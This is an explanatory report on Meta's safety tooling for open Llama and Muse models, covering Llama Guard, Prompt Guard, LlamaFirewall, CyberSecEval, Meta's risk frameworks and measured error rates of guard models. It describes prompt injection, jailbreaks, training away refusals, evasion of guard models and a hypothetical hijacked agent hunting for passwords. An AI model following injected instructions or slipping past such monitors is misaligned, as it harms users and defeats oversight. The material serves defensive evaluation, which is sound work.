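# Meta's system-level safety case for open Llama models and the reception of its LlamaCon protections

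## From Purple Llama to the LlamaCon announcement

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, has released since early 2023. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights (the trained numbers that determine how a model responds) and run the model on their own machines or train it further. Meta calls this "open source". A closed model stays on its maker's servers, and customers use it over the internet. Llama had passed one billion downloads by April 29, 2025, according to Meta's *Everything we announced at our first-ever LlamaCon* (2025), an overview of the company's first event for Llama developers.

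Once a copy of a Llama model is on a developer's machine, Meta cannot monitor the traffic, filter it or cut anyone off. Much of the daily safety work therefore falls to the developer, meaning whoever builds and runs an application on the model. Meta has published tools for this work since 2023, and the safeguards it released at LlamaCon are the 2025 generation of those tools.

### One request, three checkpoints

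Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) describes two levels at which a developer can reduce risk, the model and the system. A model-level safeguard is trained into the model itself, chiefly as refusal of harmful requests. Meta adds it by training the model further on example answers, human ratings and the results of testers' attacks. A system-level safeguard is a separate component placed around the model, such as a filter on its inputs or outputs. The crudest filter is a blocklist of forbidden words, which may stop a medical question because it contains a sexual term. A classifier that responds to meaning is better but takes more work to build. A guard model is a classifier that is itself a language model, trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

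*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates Meta's guard model of the same name with a short exchange about a tiger. A developer who has built a chatbot on a Llama model could use Llama Guard to check both users' messages and the chatbot's replies.

1. **Input filter.** A user asks how to buy a tiger in America. Before the chatbot's model receives the question, the application sends it to Llama Guard with a written list of forbidden categories and an instruction to check the user's message. Llama Guard returns "safe".
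2. **Model.** The application passes the question on. Model-level safeguards apply here: if the user had asked for help with a burglary, the model's training might have produced a refusal. In this case the model answers, and tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one.
3. **Output filter.** The application sends the whole conversation back to Llama Guard, now with an instruction to check the chatbot's message. Llama Guard returns "unsafe", and on a second line the code for criminal planning.

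Llama Guard only produces that label. The developer's own code has to withhold the reply, replace it with a stock refusal or log the exchange for human review.

The question was harmless, so an input filter alone would have let the reply through. Inan and colleagues argue that checking prompts and checking responses are different tasks, because users mostly ask for information while chatbots supply it. The moderation services already on the market did not separate the two. Either kind of filter can miss unsafe items or flag safe ones. Recall is the share of unsafe items that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags. Tuning a filter to improve one usually worsens the other.

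The two levels also reach an application differently. Refusal training is part of the model's weights, so developers get it by downloading the model, but Llama Guard is a separate download that protects an application only if the developer installs it.

### Purple Llama

Meta launched Purple Llama on December 7, 2023, five months after Llama 2. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) presents it as an umbrella project for open safety tools and tests, meant to "level the playing field" for developers who want to deploy generative AI responsibly. This seems to mean giving small developers the kind of protection that large companies can build for themselves. Meta wrote that it had already prioritized cybersecurity and prompt safety in its own products, and it licensed the new tools permissively for both research and commercial use. The partners it named included Amazon's cloud division, Google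 Cloud, Microsoft, Nvidia and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

"Purple" comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, a blue team defends it, and a purple team does both. The first two tools fit the red and blue roles fairly well. One is a benchmark that probes models for dangerous behaviour, and the other is a filter that stops some of it.

Meta made the filter, Llama Guard, by training the smallest Llama 2 model, with seven billion parameters, on about 14,000 prompts and responses labelled by its in-house red team. It chose that size to keep running costs down. The six original risk categories range from violence and hate to suicide and self-harm. Because the list is part of the text that Llama Guard receives with each request, a developer can rewrite it without retraining the model. The commercial moderation services that Inan and colleagues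 examined, by contrast, each enforced a fixed policy.

In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) used the CyberSecEval benchmark to test seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families. Half of the benchmark tests whether models write insecure code. An automatic detector with 189 rules searched open-source software for known bad practices, such as using a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. In one version of the test, the researchers then gave each model the ten lines before a detected weakness and checked whether it wrote the same weakness again. The other half consists of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and a second language model judges whether each answer would help an attacker. On average, the models suggested vulnerable code 30% of the time and complied with 53% of the attack requests, and the models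 that were better at coding did both more often.

CyberSecEval measures models for the people who train or choose them and does not block anything, whereas Llama Guard acts on live traffic. Meta has grouped both kinds of tool together ever since. At the launch, it also repeated advice from its Llama 2 use guide (Meta, 2023) that developers should check and filter all model inputs and outputs according to content rules that suit the application.

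### New tools with each Llama

Meta released its next additions, Llama Guard 2, CyberSecEval 2 and Code Shield, with Llama 3 on April 18, 2024. Code Shield is a filter that catches insecure code as a model produces it. In the launch post, Meta (2024) described a "system-level approach" that "puts the developer in the driver's seat".

Three months later, on July 23, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) lists the tools that accompanied it. Llama Guard 3 extended the filter to eight languages and longer conversations. Prompt Guard was a new classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections, two kinds of attack that Llama Guard's content categories do not describe. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training. A prompt injection is a set of instructions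 hidden in untrusted data, such as a web page, which the model then follows as if its user had given them. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a page may therefore be a victim without having typed anything unusual.

The third item, *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), added tests of what a model could do for an attacker, including automated social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) and cyber operations that run without a human. In its post, Meta separates risks to application developers (insecure code and prompt injection) from risks to third parties (phishing and automated hacking). Third parties are people who neither built nor used the application but are harmed by someone else's use of a model. Developers can install Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard to address the risks to them. For the third-party risks, Meta tested the model itself and reported detecting no meaningful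 increase in what attackers could do.

### What Meta announced on April 29, 2025

LlamaCon took place a few weeks after the release of Llama 4. Most of the day was about building with Llama, including a preview of a service through which Meta hosts the models itself. Meta covered the safety items in a separate post, *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025).

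| Item | Purpose | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, for text and images together | Developers of AI applications |
| LlamaFirewall | Coordinates several guard models and scanners to stop prompt injection, insecure code and risky plug-in use | Developers of AI applications |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | Detects jailbreaks and prompt injections better than its predecessor | Developers of AI applications |
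| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | Does the same job with up to 75% less delay and computing cost, at a small loss of performance | Developers of AI applications |
| CyberSecEval 4 | Measures how well AI systems perform defensive security work | Security teams and model makers |
| Llama Defenders Program | Gives partner organisations open, early-access and closed AI tools for their own security | Selected organisations |
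| Private Processing (preview) | Lets people use AI on WhatsApp messages that Meta cannot read | WhatsApp users |

The first four rows continue the line from Purple Llama. LlamaFirewall departs most from that line because Meta designed it for agents, AI systems that take actions such as editing a company's code or working through a mailbox. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls the tool a "final layer of defense" and reports that Meta runs it in production. Despite its name, the tool does not depend on Llama. Sahana Chennabasappa, the paper's lead author, said in Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* that it works with any AI system, open or closed, that lets developers add security mechanisms.

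Earlier versions of CyberSecEval measured the harm that a model might do, and CyberSecEval 4 adds tests of whether a model can help a defender. One test, AutoPatchBench, contains 136 real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, all found by fuzzing, which feeds a program semi-random input until it crashes. An AI system has to write a patch for each vulnerability. Because a careless patch can stop the crash but break the program's normal function, the benchmark fuzzes the patched program again and compares its internal state with that of a version repaired by a human. In a trial on 113 of the simpler cases, Meta (2025) found that several models produced a patch that stopped the crash about 60% of the time, but only 5 to 11% of the cases ended with a patch that passed every check.

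The other new part, CyberSOCEval, which Meta developed with the security company CrowdStrike, tests models on the work of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Unveils New Advances in AI Security and Privacy Protection* reported that it would follow a few weeks after the announcement. In *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) gave models logs of malware running in a sealed environment and asked multiple-choice questions about them, counting an answer as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. The models answered 23 to 34% of these questions correctly, and 43 to 53% of a second set about published threat reports. As with AutoPatchBench, newer releases have since overtaken the models tested, but the scores explain why Meta thought defenders needed a way to measure such tools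 before buying them.

### The Llama Defenders Program

The Defenders Program is the least open part of a release that Meta presented as open source. The company's overview of LlamaCon describes the program's members as "select trusted partners". Two of the program's tools deal with synthetic voices. The Llama Generated Audio Detector classifies a recording as AI-made or not, and the Llama Audio Watermark Detector checks for an inaudible mark that a generator has embedded in the sound. Meta named the telephone companies AT&T and Bell Canada and the customer-service software firm Zendesk as launch partners. According to Meta's *Llama Defenders Program*, Zendesk uses the audio detector to help spot artificial voices that may be impersonating a customer or an executive. Other organisations must ask for information through the program's website. Meta does not explain the restriction in the announcement,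 but one plausible reason is that a fraudster with a private copy of a detector could keep adjusting a fake voice until it passed.

A third tool, the Automated Sensitive Doc Classification Tool, appears under the same heading but is free for anyone to download. Meta built it for internal use. It extracts the text of a company's files, uses Llama to find sensitive content and applies security labels through Google Drive, according to Help Net Security's *Meta open-sources AI tool to automatically classify sensitive documents*. The company can then restrict who opens or shares the labelled files, or keep its AI systems from searching them.

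None of these tools filters what a Llama application receives or produces. The audio detectors are the part of the announcement that comes closest to serving third parties, because they protect people who receive an AI system's output, whoever built the system. They protect people only where a partner such as a telephone company has deployed them.

Private Processing is for WhatsApp users rather than developers or security teams. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes an optional feature for tasks such as summarising unread messages. The user's phone encrypts the request so that only a sealed environment on Meta's servers can open it, a relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the system keeps no messages after the session. Meta promised to publish the software images so that outside researchers could check these claims. The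 design is meant to stop anyone, including Meta's own staff, from reading private messages, and does not address whether a model's answers are harmful.

The announcement contains very little argument. Meta states what each tool does and where to get it, and comes closest to giving a reason when it says that helping defenders matters because software will need to be more robust as more capable AI models become available. Meta's reasons for placing safeguards around the model are in older documents, namely the use guides, the launch posts for Llama 3 and 3.1, and the model cards, the technical descriptions that accompany each release. In the April 2024 guide, for example, Meta argues that developers can handle some risks better late in building a product than it can in training the model.

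## Meta's case for safeguards around the model

Meta has never set out its argument for system-level safeguards in one place, but the pieces make a stronger argument together than any does alone. Roughly, Meta argues that an application's developer, unlike Meta, knows what "safe" means for that application, and that some protections do damage if added too early. A model should therefore be one part of a larger system, and Meta can help by giving away some of the other parts.

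### Why the developer, and why late

When Meta trains a Llama model, it does not know whether developers will use it in a customer-service bot, a coding tool or a game, but a finished product has a specific purpose and audience. In its July 2024 use guide, Meta calls the system level "the venue for the most context-specific safety mitigations" and asks developers to write a content policy that accounts for local law, the sector and the needs of particular users, such as children. One example in the guide is a policy against helping with scams. If a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works, refusing is the cautious response but fails someone who wants to avoid being cheated, while a full explanation would help that person and might also help a swindler. Meta thinks escaping this trade-off is "probably impossible", so it wants each developer to decide how much caution suits the audience.

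The claim about timing is less obvious. Meta writes that some early mitigations "can be detrimental to the performance and safety of the model". A heavy-handed restriction could clearly hurt performance. Near the end of the guide, Meta explains how early mitigation could also hurt safety. If a company removes too much unsafe material from the training data, the model may not recognise such material later, which makes safety training less effective. Meta gives no measurements for this, and it limits the claim to "some" mitigations and "some" risks. The guide also contains a simpler reason for adding protection late. Meta tells developers to expect that users will get around some of the safeguards in the model even after rigorous testing, and a filter on the input gives developers a second chance to stop them.

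Meta concludes from this that a Llama model is one component of a larger system, and its model cards describe the models as "not designed to be deployed in isolation". The argument is most convincing for models that use outside tools. A tool can send a poisoned request to the model, and the model can write a malicious query for the tool. Meta cannot check the tool in advance, because the developer chooses it after downloading the weights. Meta therefore recommends Prompt Guard for spotting attacks that arrive through a tool, and Llama Guard for checking the tool's text before a user sees it. Languages raise a similar problem. Meta tuned Llama 3.1 for safety in eight languages and lets developers extend it to others, but those developers have to make the model safe in any language they add.

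A small company might accept all of this and still have no filters, because building a good classifier takes labelled examples and people who know how to attack a model. Meta gives its own classifiers away for this reason. In the Llama 3.1 launch post, Meta says developers told it that the tools work best when they can be tailored to the application, and it published instructions for doing so. It also worked with Amazon's cloud division, Nvidia and the data company Databricks to distribute safety tools along with the models. For Llama 4, Meta's *Developer Use Guide* matches resources to each stage of building a product and adds advice on agents.

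Tailoring is also the part of Meta's offer that helps small developers least. The free tools narrow their gap with large companies but don't close it. Meta advises them to train Prompt Guard further on data from their own application, and a two-person company may have neither the data nor the time.

### A clinic and a children's tutor

An advice service for a sexual health clinic and a homework tutor for nine-year-olds could both run on the same Llama model. If someone asks each of them how HIV passes between partners, the clinic's service has to answer in plain sexual terms, while the tutor should probably give a much simpler answer or suggest asking a parent or teacher.

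Meta cannot solve this by training the model, because training it to refuse would make the clinic's service useless and training it to answer in full would make the tutor unsuitable. The right response depends on who is asking, which the two developers know. Without retraining anything, the clinic can delete sexual content from Llama Guard's list of forbidden categories and keep self-harm, and the tutor's developer can keep both and add other subjects. They could also describe the audience in the model's standing instructions, but again only the developer can do this, after release.

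If Meta had removed all sexual material from the training data, the clinic's service would lack knowledge it needs, and no filter could restore it. The tutor would be more likely to miss a child's description of abuse and continue the lesson, because its model would have seen no such text. The early mitigation would harm performance in one product and safety in the other, much as Meta's guide predicts.

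The example favors Meta's argument, though, because both developers are conscientious and the disputed content is legitimate in some settings. Neither the clinic nor the tutor needs a method for making a nerve agent, so knowledge of the audience gives no reason to leave that decision to the developer. The person asking may also have downloaded the model himself, which makes him the developer. The argument from context covers much everyday moderation but does not cover the most dangerous requests, for which Meta has other measures.

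### What Meta does before release

Meta built some of those measures into the model's training. Llama 3.1 went through several rounds, each combining training on example answers, direct preference optimisation (which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Child safety specialists ran their own red-team sessions, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the results.

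Meta also ran uplift tests on the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters. These tests measure how much more a person can do with a model than without it. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta compared access to the model with use of the internet. Outside experts helped with the work, which focused on attackers of low and moderate skill. The testers modelled several stages of an attack plan, had experts review the model's output, and examined whether connecting the model to tools would help an attacker.

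The cyber tests covered phishing, automated hacking, help for human hackers working at larger scale, and the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Meta reported no meaningful uplift for either cyberattacks or weapons.

Much of the case for releasing the weights depends on that finding. If Llama 3.1 405B gives attackers nothing beyond what a search engine would, it matters little that they will run it without Llama Guard. But the finding covers one model in July 2024, and its weapons results mainly concern people without advanced training. Meta has to establish the finding again for every stronger model.

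The Frontier AI Framework, which Meta published on February 3, 2025, was supposed to make that routine. Meta linked it to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed in May 2024, and applied it to future models that would match or exceed the most advanced ones. The framework sorted models by how far they could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta would stop developing a model at the "critical" level and would not release one at the "high" level. So by the time of LlamaCon, twelve weeks after the framework's publication, Meta had a written threshold for withholding a model.

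### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has also defended opening models in the first place. In a letter that accompanied Llama 3.1 in July 2024, he argued that open models receive more outside scrutiny and keep a few companies from controlling the technology. Meta repeated the second point in the launch post and added that it expects openness to lead to safer outcomes across society.

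Zuckerberg returned to the subject of concentrated power in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published on August 10, 2026. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, he says, one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and fix their own weaknesses. He adds that defenders will have more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models, and that Hugging Face had recently relied on open models to patch flaws during a security incident.

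The argument is strongest in computer security, where a scan that shows an attacker a flaw also shows the owner what to fix. But owners still have to fix flaws before attackers use them, and many organisations are slow. The argument is harder to make for biology, because nobody can protect a population as quickly as they can patch software. Zuckerberg is more cautious here. He writes that there are few precedents, and that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. He wants governments to control physical materials and approve treatments faster. He also says that Meta and others should change course if harmful examples begin to appear, but with a pandemic agent the first example might itself be a disaster.

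Zuckerberg expects well-equipped defenders to protect third parties, and filters that developers install play no part in his reasoning. His argument fits the defensive part of the LlamaCon release, such as AutoPatchBench and the audio detectors, better than it fits Llama Guard. He does accept some limits on release. According to the essay, Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them.

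### The 2026 framework

On April 7, 2026, Meta replaced the 2025 framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Under the old main standard, a model reached the upper risk levels if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Now it need only "substantially contribute" to one, so more models should qualify. But the required response is less strict. "Stop" has become "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" has become "Deploy with mitigations", provided Meta first shows that the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

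The next day, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta wrote that the same standards apply to open and closed releases. The tests differ because anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals. For an open release, Meta assumes that attackers can do this, and it trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it.

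In the framework's first round of cyber tests, a model gets ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking exercises. If its success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates the cyber risk as moderate or lower. As an illustrative threshold, a model rated above moderate for biological risk must respond safely to at least 80% of the questions in a test called BioTIER, and to at least 40% when testers use common jailbreak methods. At 40%, the model would still respond unsafely to more than half of the dangerous requests, which seems a low bar for weights that Meta can never recall.

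The framework also includes system-level safeguards, mostly ones Meta applies on its own servers. Meta uses LlamaFirewall there against prompt injection, and lists rate limits, identity checks and abuse monitoring among the measures it may test with a model. None of these apply to someone who runs the weights on their own hardware. The framework also covers only catastrophic harms, so preventing a fraud against one pensioner depends on the model's own training or on whatever safeguards the developer has installed.

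### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark

Meta's first open model under the new framework was Muse Glimmer, released on August 10, 2026, the same day as Zuckerberg's essay. It has about 30 billion parameters and runs on a good home computer. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate the larger Muse Spark. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta explains that Glimmer is generally weaker than Muse Spark and so falls outside the framework's definition of frontier AI. Meta assessed the model anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated all three risks moderate or lower.

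Meta based only the chemical and biological rating on tests of Glimmer itself, and inferred the other two from the ratings of the stronger Muse Spark 1.0. In the biology and chemistry tests, Glimmer scored about as well as two open models of similar size, and below the larger open model Kimi K3 on all six benchmarks. Meta took this as evidence that the release was unlikely to enable new threats, and further tests on the obstacles that real attackers face supported the same conclusion. In 2024, Meta had used the internet as the baseline for Llama 3.1 instead of other open models. Comparing a model with other open models makes sense if the question is what one more release adds, but it loosens the standard whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model.

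Meta "strongly" recommends using Glimmer within a larger system with additional guardrails, and suggests that a human confirm any action that an agent cannot undo. The release includes the weights, two compressed versions, an image encoder and a small model that speeds up generation, but no guard model. The card does not refer developers to Llama Guard or LlamaFirewall, although LlamaFirewall works with any open model. Developers have reason to add guardrails, since 28.4% of attacks on Glimmer succeeded on a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents. The card also states that Glimmer is not intended for people under 18, and that anyone who builds a product minors may use, as the developer of the children's tutor would, must assess and reduce the risks.

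For a while, it was unclear whether Meta would open the larger model. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentioned only that developers would get access to it. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* reported that Muse Spark would stay closed.

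Meta released the weights on October 15, 2026, under the name Muse Spark Open, confirming Fortune's report. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the version. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end desktop computers. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because open weights raise considerations of their own, and that the model met the release thresholds of its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The announcement mentions no guard model. For the most capable weights it has published, Meta's stated protections against misuse are the safety training and the release thresholds, and it leaves filters to developers.

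## How well the safeguards work when installed

A developer who follows Meta's advice runs Llama Guard 4 on the model's inputs and outputs and, if the application is an agent, adds LlamaFirewall. The benefit depends mainly on how often these tools miss real threats and how often they flag harmless content.

### How Llama Guard 4 works

Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and fits on a single graphics processor. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a "mixture-of-experts" model. In each of Scout's expert layers, one shared block handles all text, and a router chooses among sixteen specialised blocks. According to Meta's model card on Hugging Face, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta deleted the specialised blocks and the routers, kept the shared blocks, and trained the remaining model to label content. Llama Guard 4 replaces the text and image versions of Llama Guard 3. Meta reused their training data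 and added multilingual examples and examples with two to five images.

The guard sorts unsafe content into 14 categories. Thirteen follow a standard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice (such as medical or legal), privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. Meta added code interpreter abuse, meaning attempts to misuse a tool that runs code. Some categories require facts that a classifier may not have. For example, it can't tell whether a damaging claim about a living person is false, or when a polling station closes, unless it learned the answer in training. In the model card, Meta recommends more complex systems for applications where defamation, intellectual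 property or elections matter a lot.

Developers also have to choose whether to filter the model's inputs, its outputs or both. An input filter catches an unsafe request before the model processes it, but it also blocks requests that the model would have handled well. If someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, a good model might reply with sympathy and a helpline number, and an input filter could prevent that reply. An output filter checks only the model's response, so it lets that reply through, but the model has to write the response first. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also increased refusals more. Meta says that using both gives additional security.

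### Meta's own results

Meta tested the guard as an output filter on an in-house test set. The card and Hugging Face's release post give these figures, with changes from Llama Guard 3 in percentage points:

| Material | Recall | False positive rate | Change in recall | Change in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | +4 | −3 |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | −2 | −1 |
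| One image | 41% | 9% | +10 | 0 |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | +20 | −1 |

In English, the guard is modestly better than its predecessor, since recall rose without the usual increase in false alarms. On average across the other languages (French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai), it misses more than half of unsafe responses, slightly more than its predecessor did. The average may hide large differences between languages such as Spanish and Thai.

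The 20-point gain on several images overstates the improvement. Llama Guard 3 could accept only one image, so Meta showed it the last image of each set, and it could not detect problems in the others. Meta also tells developers that any text accompanying an image should be in English, that the guard cannot classify an image without text, and that it does not support images made by generative AI, which rules out many of the images people now upload.

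Meta left competitors' guards out of the card because they follow different safety policies. This is a fair reason, since a filter that doesn't cover defamation would score badly on a test that includes it. But without a comparison, developers can't tell from the card whether 69% is good.

### Ten thousand responses

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 responses in English and 500 of them are unsafe. With a recall of 69%, the output filter catches about 345 and misses 155. It also wrongly flags 11% of the 9,500 safe responses, or about 1,045. If the developer withholds everything flagged, the unsafe share of what users see falls from 5% to 1.8%, but three out of four withheld responses are harmless.

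The ratio of false alarms to real catches rises as the model gets safer. If only 100 of the 10,000 responses were unsafe, the filter would catch 69 of them and wrongly flag 1,089 safe ones, about sixteen false alarms for each real catch. Human reviewers checking the flagged responses would mostly read harmless text. A developer could reduce this problem by acting only on the most serious categories and logging the rest.

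These numbers probably overstate how often false alarms would occur in ordinary use. Safety test sets tend to include safe items that resemble unsafe ones, whereas ordinary users mostly ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets. There is less reason to adjust the recall figure, because unsafe responses in real traffic could be easier or harder to recognise than Meta's examples.

### Two layers of protection

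The example starts from the responses the model writes, so it doesn't show the effect of the model's own refusals. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses 900. The other 100 produce unsafe responses, and the output filter catches 69 of them. The remaining 31 are 3.1% of the requests, compared with the 10% that would get through if refusals were the only safeguard.

That calculation multiplies the two failure rates (10% × 31%), which is correct only if the errors are independent. This means the unsafe responses that the model still produces after training must be no harder for the filter to recognise than unsafe responses in general. If the filter caught only 40% of them, 60 would get through instead of 31.

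Llama Guard 4 may miss some of the same problems as the Llama 4 model it protects. The guard is a cut-down version of Llama 4 Scout, so it shares Scout's early training and may share its blind spots, for example in a language that both learned poorly. An output filter can still help because it reads the answer as well as the request, and an oddly worded request that confused the model may still produce a plainly unsafe answer. A guard from another company might share fewer of the model's blind spots. In *Llama Protections*, Meta advises developers to combine its tools with other guardrails because no single one prevents every risk.

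Protect AI's *Llama 4 Series Vulnerability Assessment* tested Llama 4 Scout with Llama Guard 4 installed and found that the guardrails blocked 66.2% of the prompts in the company's attack library. About a third of the attacks therefore got through, far more than in the multiplication above. Protect AI sells competing security tools, so it had a commercial interest in finding gaps, and its prompts were different from Meta's test material and presumably harder. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on the multiplied figure when users are hostile. Attackers can also evade guard models themselves, as Meta acknowledges in its model card.

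### How it compares with other guards

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a much broader comparison, covering 33 safety filters and attack detectors from 17 developers. None of the three researchers sells a guard product. They tested content filtering on 100 harmful examples per category and 300 harmless ones, and repeated the test five times. They also included general-purpose language models, which they simply asked whether a text was harmful. Their detection rate is the same as recall.

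| System | Recall on prompts | False positives on prompts | Recall on responses | False positives on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

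Llama Guard 4 ranked twentieth of 24 systems on prompts and twentieth of 23 on responses. Its size does not explain this, since a version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, a twentieth as many, caught more than 92% of both harmful prompts and harmful responses. Part of Qwen3Guard's lead comes from its strict setting, which counts content the model labels "controversial" as harmful. Without that setting, the larger Qwen3Guard caught 82.3% of harmful prompts and 88.8% of harmful responses, a smaller lead over Llama Guard 4.

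Meta's objection about mismatched policies also applies here. Waibl and colleagues included a category for academic dishonesty, plagiarism and spam, which have no category of their own in Llama Guard 4, and it caught only 43% of those responses. It also did badly on manipulation (53%), which Meta's list covers only in part, through fraud, scams and false voting information. Leaving out both categories raises its average on responses to about 91%, but Qwen3Guard's rises to 98%. The mismatch also can't explain why Llama Guard 4 caught only 42% of hate speech prompts, since hate speech is on Meta's list. A developer could add the missing categories to the guard's instructions, as Meta intends, but Waibl and colleagues did not test how much that helps.

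Results for the most dangerous subjects were better, at least for responses. Llama Guard 4 flagged 77% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 95% of responses. For self-harm, the figures were 64% and 89%. A response that gives a dose or a procedure is easier to judge than a short, ambiguous request. These results favour checking the output if a developer can run only one filter, although Meta found that input filters prevented more violations in some of its own tests.

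At these error rates, the filter in the earlier example would catch about 412 of the 500 unsafe responses and wrongly flag about 257 safe ones, so most flags would be correct. But Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases and generated the harmful responses with an uncensored model, which may make them unusually blatant. Error rates on real traffic probably fall between their figures and Meta's. Llama Guard 4 is a useful filter at either set of rates, but a developer choosing a filter in 2026 could get a better one for free.

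### LlamaFirewall

A chatbot that gives a bad answer has done its damage once somebody reads it, but an agent can delete files or send money before anyone sees a word. Most guard models check what enters and leaves an agent and ignore what happens in between, as *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out. LlamaFirewall checks an agent at three points:

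- **Prompt Guard 2**, a small and fast classifier, checks text from users and from outside sources for attacks.
- **AlignmentCheck** uses a large language model to compare the agent's reasoning and planned actions with what the user originally asked for. If an agent that should be booking a flight starts looking for passwords, AlignmentCheck stops it. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe it as the first open-source guardrail to audit a model's chain of thought, and as still experimental.
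- **Code Shield** scans the agent's code for known insecure patterns.

Developers can also add scanners of their own by writing a text pattern or a prompt for a language model.

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, where agents carry out everyday tasks under attack. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article about their paper, reports that attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall and about 1.7% with it. Learnopoly's *META AI OPEN-SOURCE LLAMAFIREWALL* reports that Prompt Guard 2 alone reduced attack success to 7.5%, AlignmentCheck alone to 2.9%, and the two together to 1.75%. With both in place, the agents completed 42.7% of their tasks, which Learnopoly calls a modest drop.

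These figures also allow a rough check on whether the layers fail independently. Prompt Guard 2 let through about 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and AlignmentCheck about 16%. If their errors had been independent, the two together would have reduced attack success to around 1.2%. The measured rate was 1.75%, so they missed the same attacks a little more often than independence would predict, but the result was fairly close. This makes sense because Prompt Guard 2 checks the incoming text, while AlignmentCheck checks what the agent does with it. Llama Guard 4 and a Llama model's refusals are less different from each other, so their failures may overlap more.

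On Meta's private datasets, Prompt Guard 2 detected 97.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%, and AlignmentCheck detected 83% with a false positive rate of 2.5%. Code Shield found 79% of insecure code samples, and 96% of its warnings were correct.

Prompt Guard 2 did less well on other people's data. Waibl and colleagues tested the larger version on two public collections of prompt injections, and it caught 94% of one and 23% of the other, with almost no false alarms on either. Across four sets of jailbreaks, it caught only about half on average, though it caught 93% of those collected from real users. Results evidently depend a great deal on who built the test, so Meta's 97.5% probably describes performance on attacks like those Meta had collected.

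*ActGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem with agents, though the paper proposes a rival defence, which creates some incentive to report poor results for existing ones. It tested Prompt Guard 2 with an agent based on GPT-4o mini on a benchmark called AgentDyn. In everyday tasks, Prompt Guard 2 barely reduced attack success, from 80% to 79.5%. In shopping tasks, it reduced attack success from 29% to 6%, but the share of tasks that the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 35% to 12%. Across all settings, attack success fell from 51% to 36% and completion under attack from 35% to 20%. When there was no attack, the agent completed almost as many tasks with Prompt Guard 2 as without it (45% compared with 47%), but when Prompt Guard 2 catches an attack, the user's own task often seems to fail as well.

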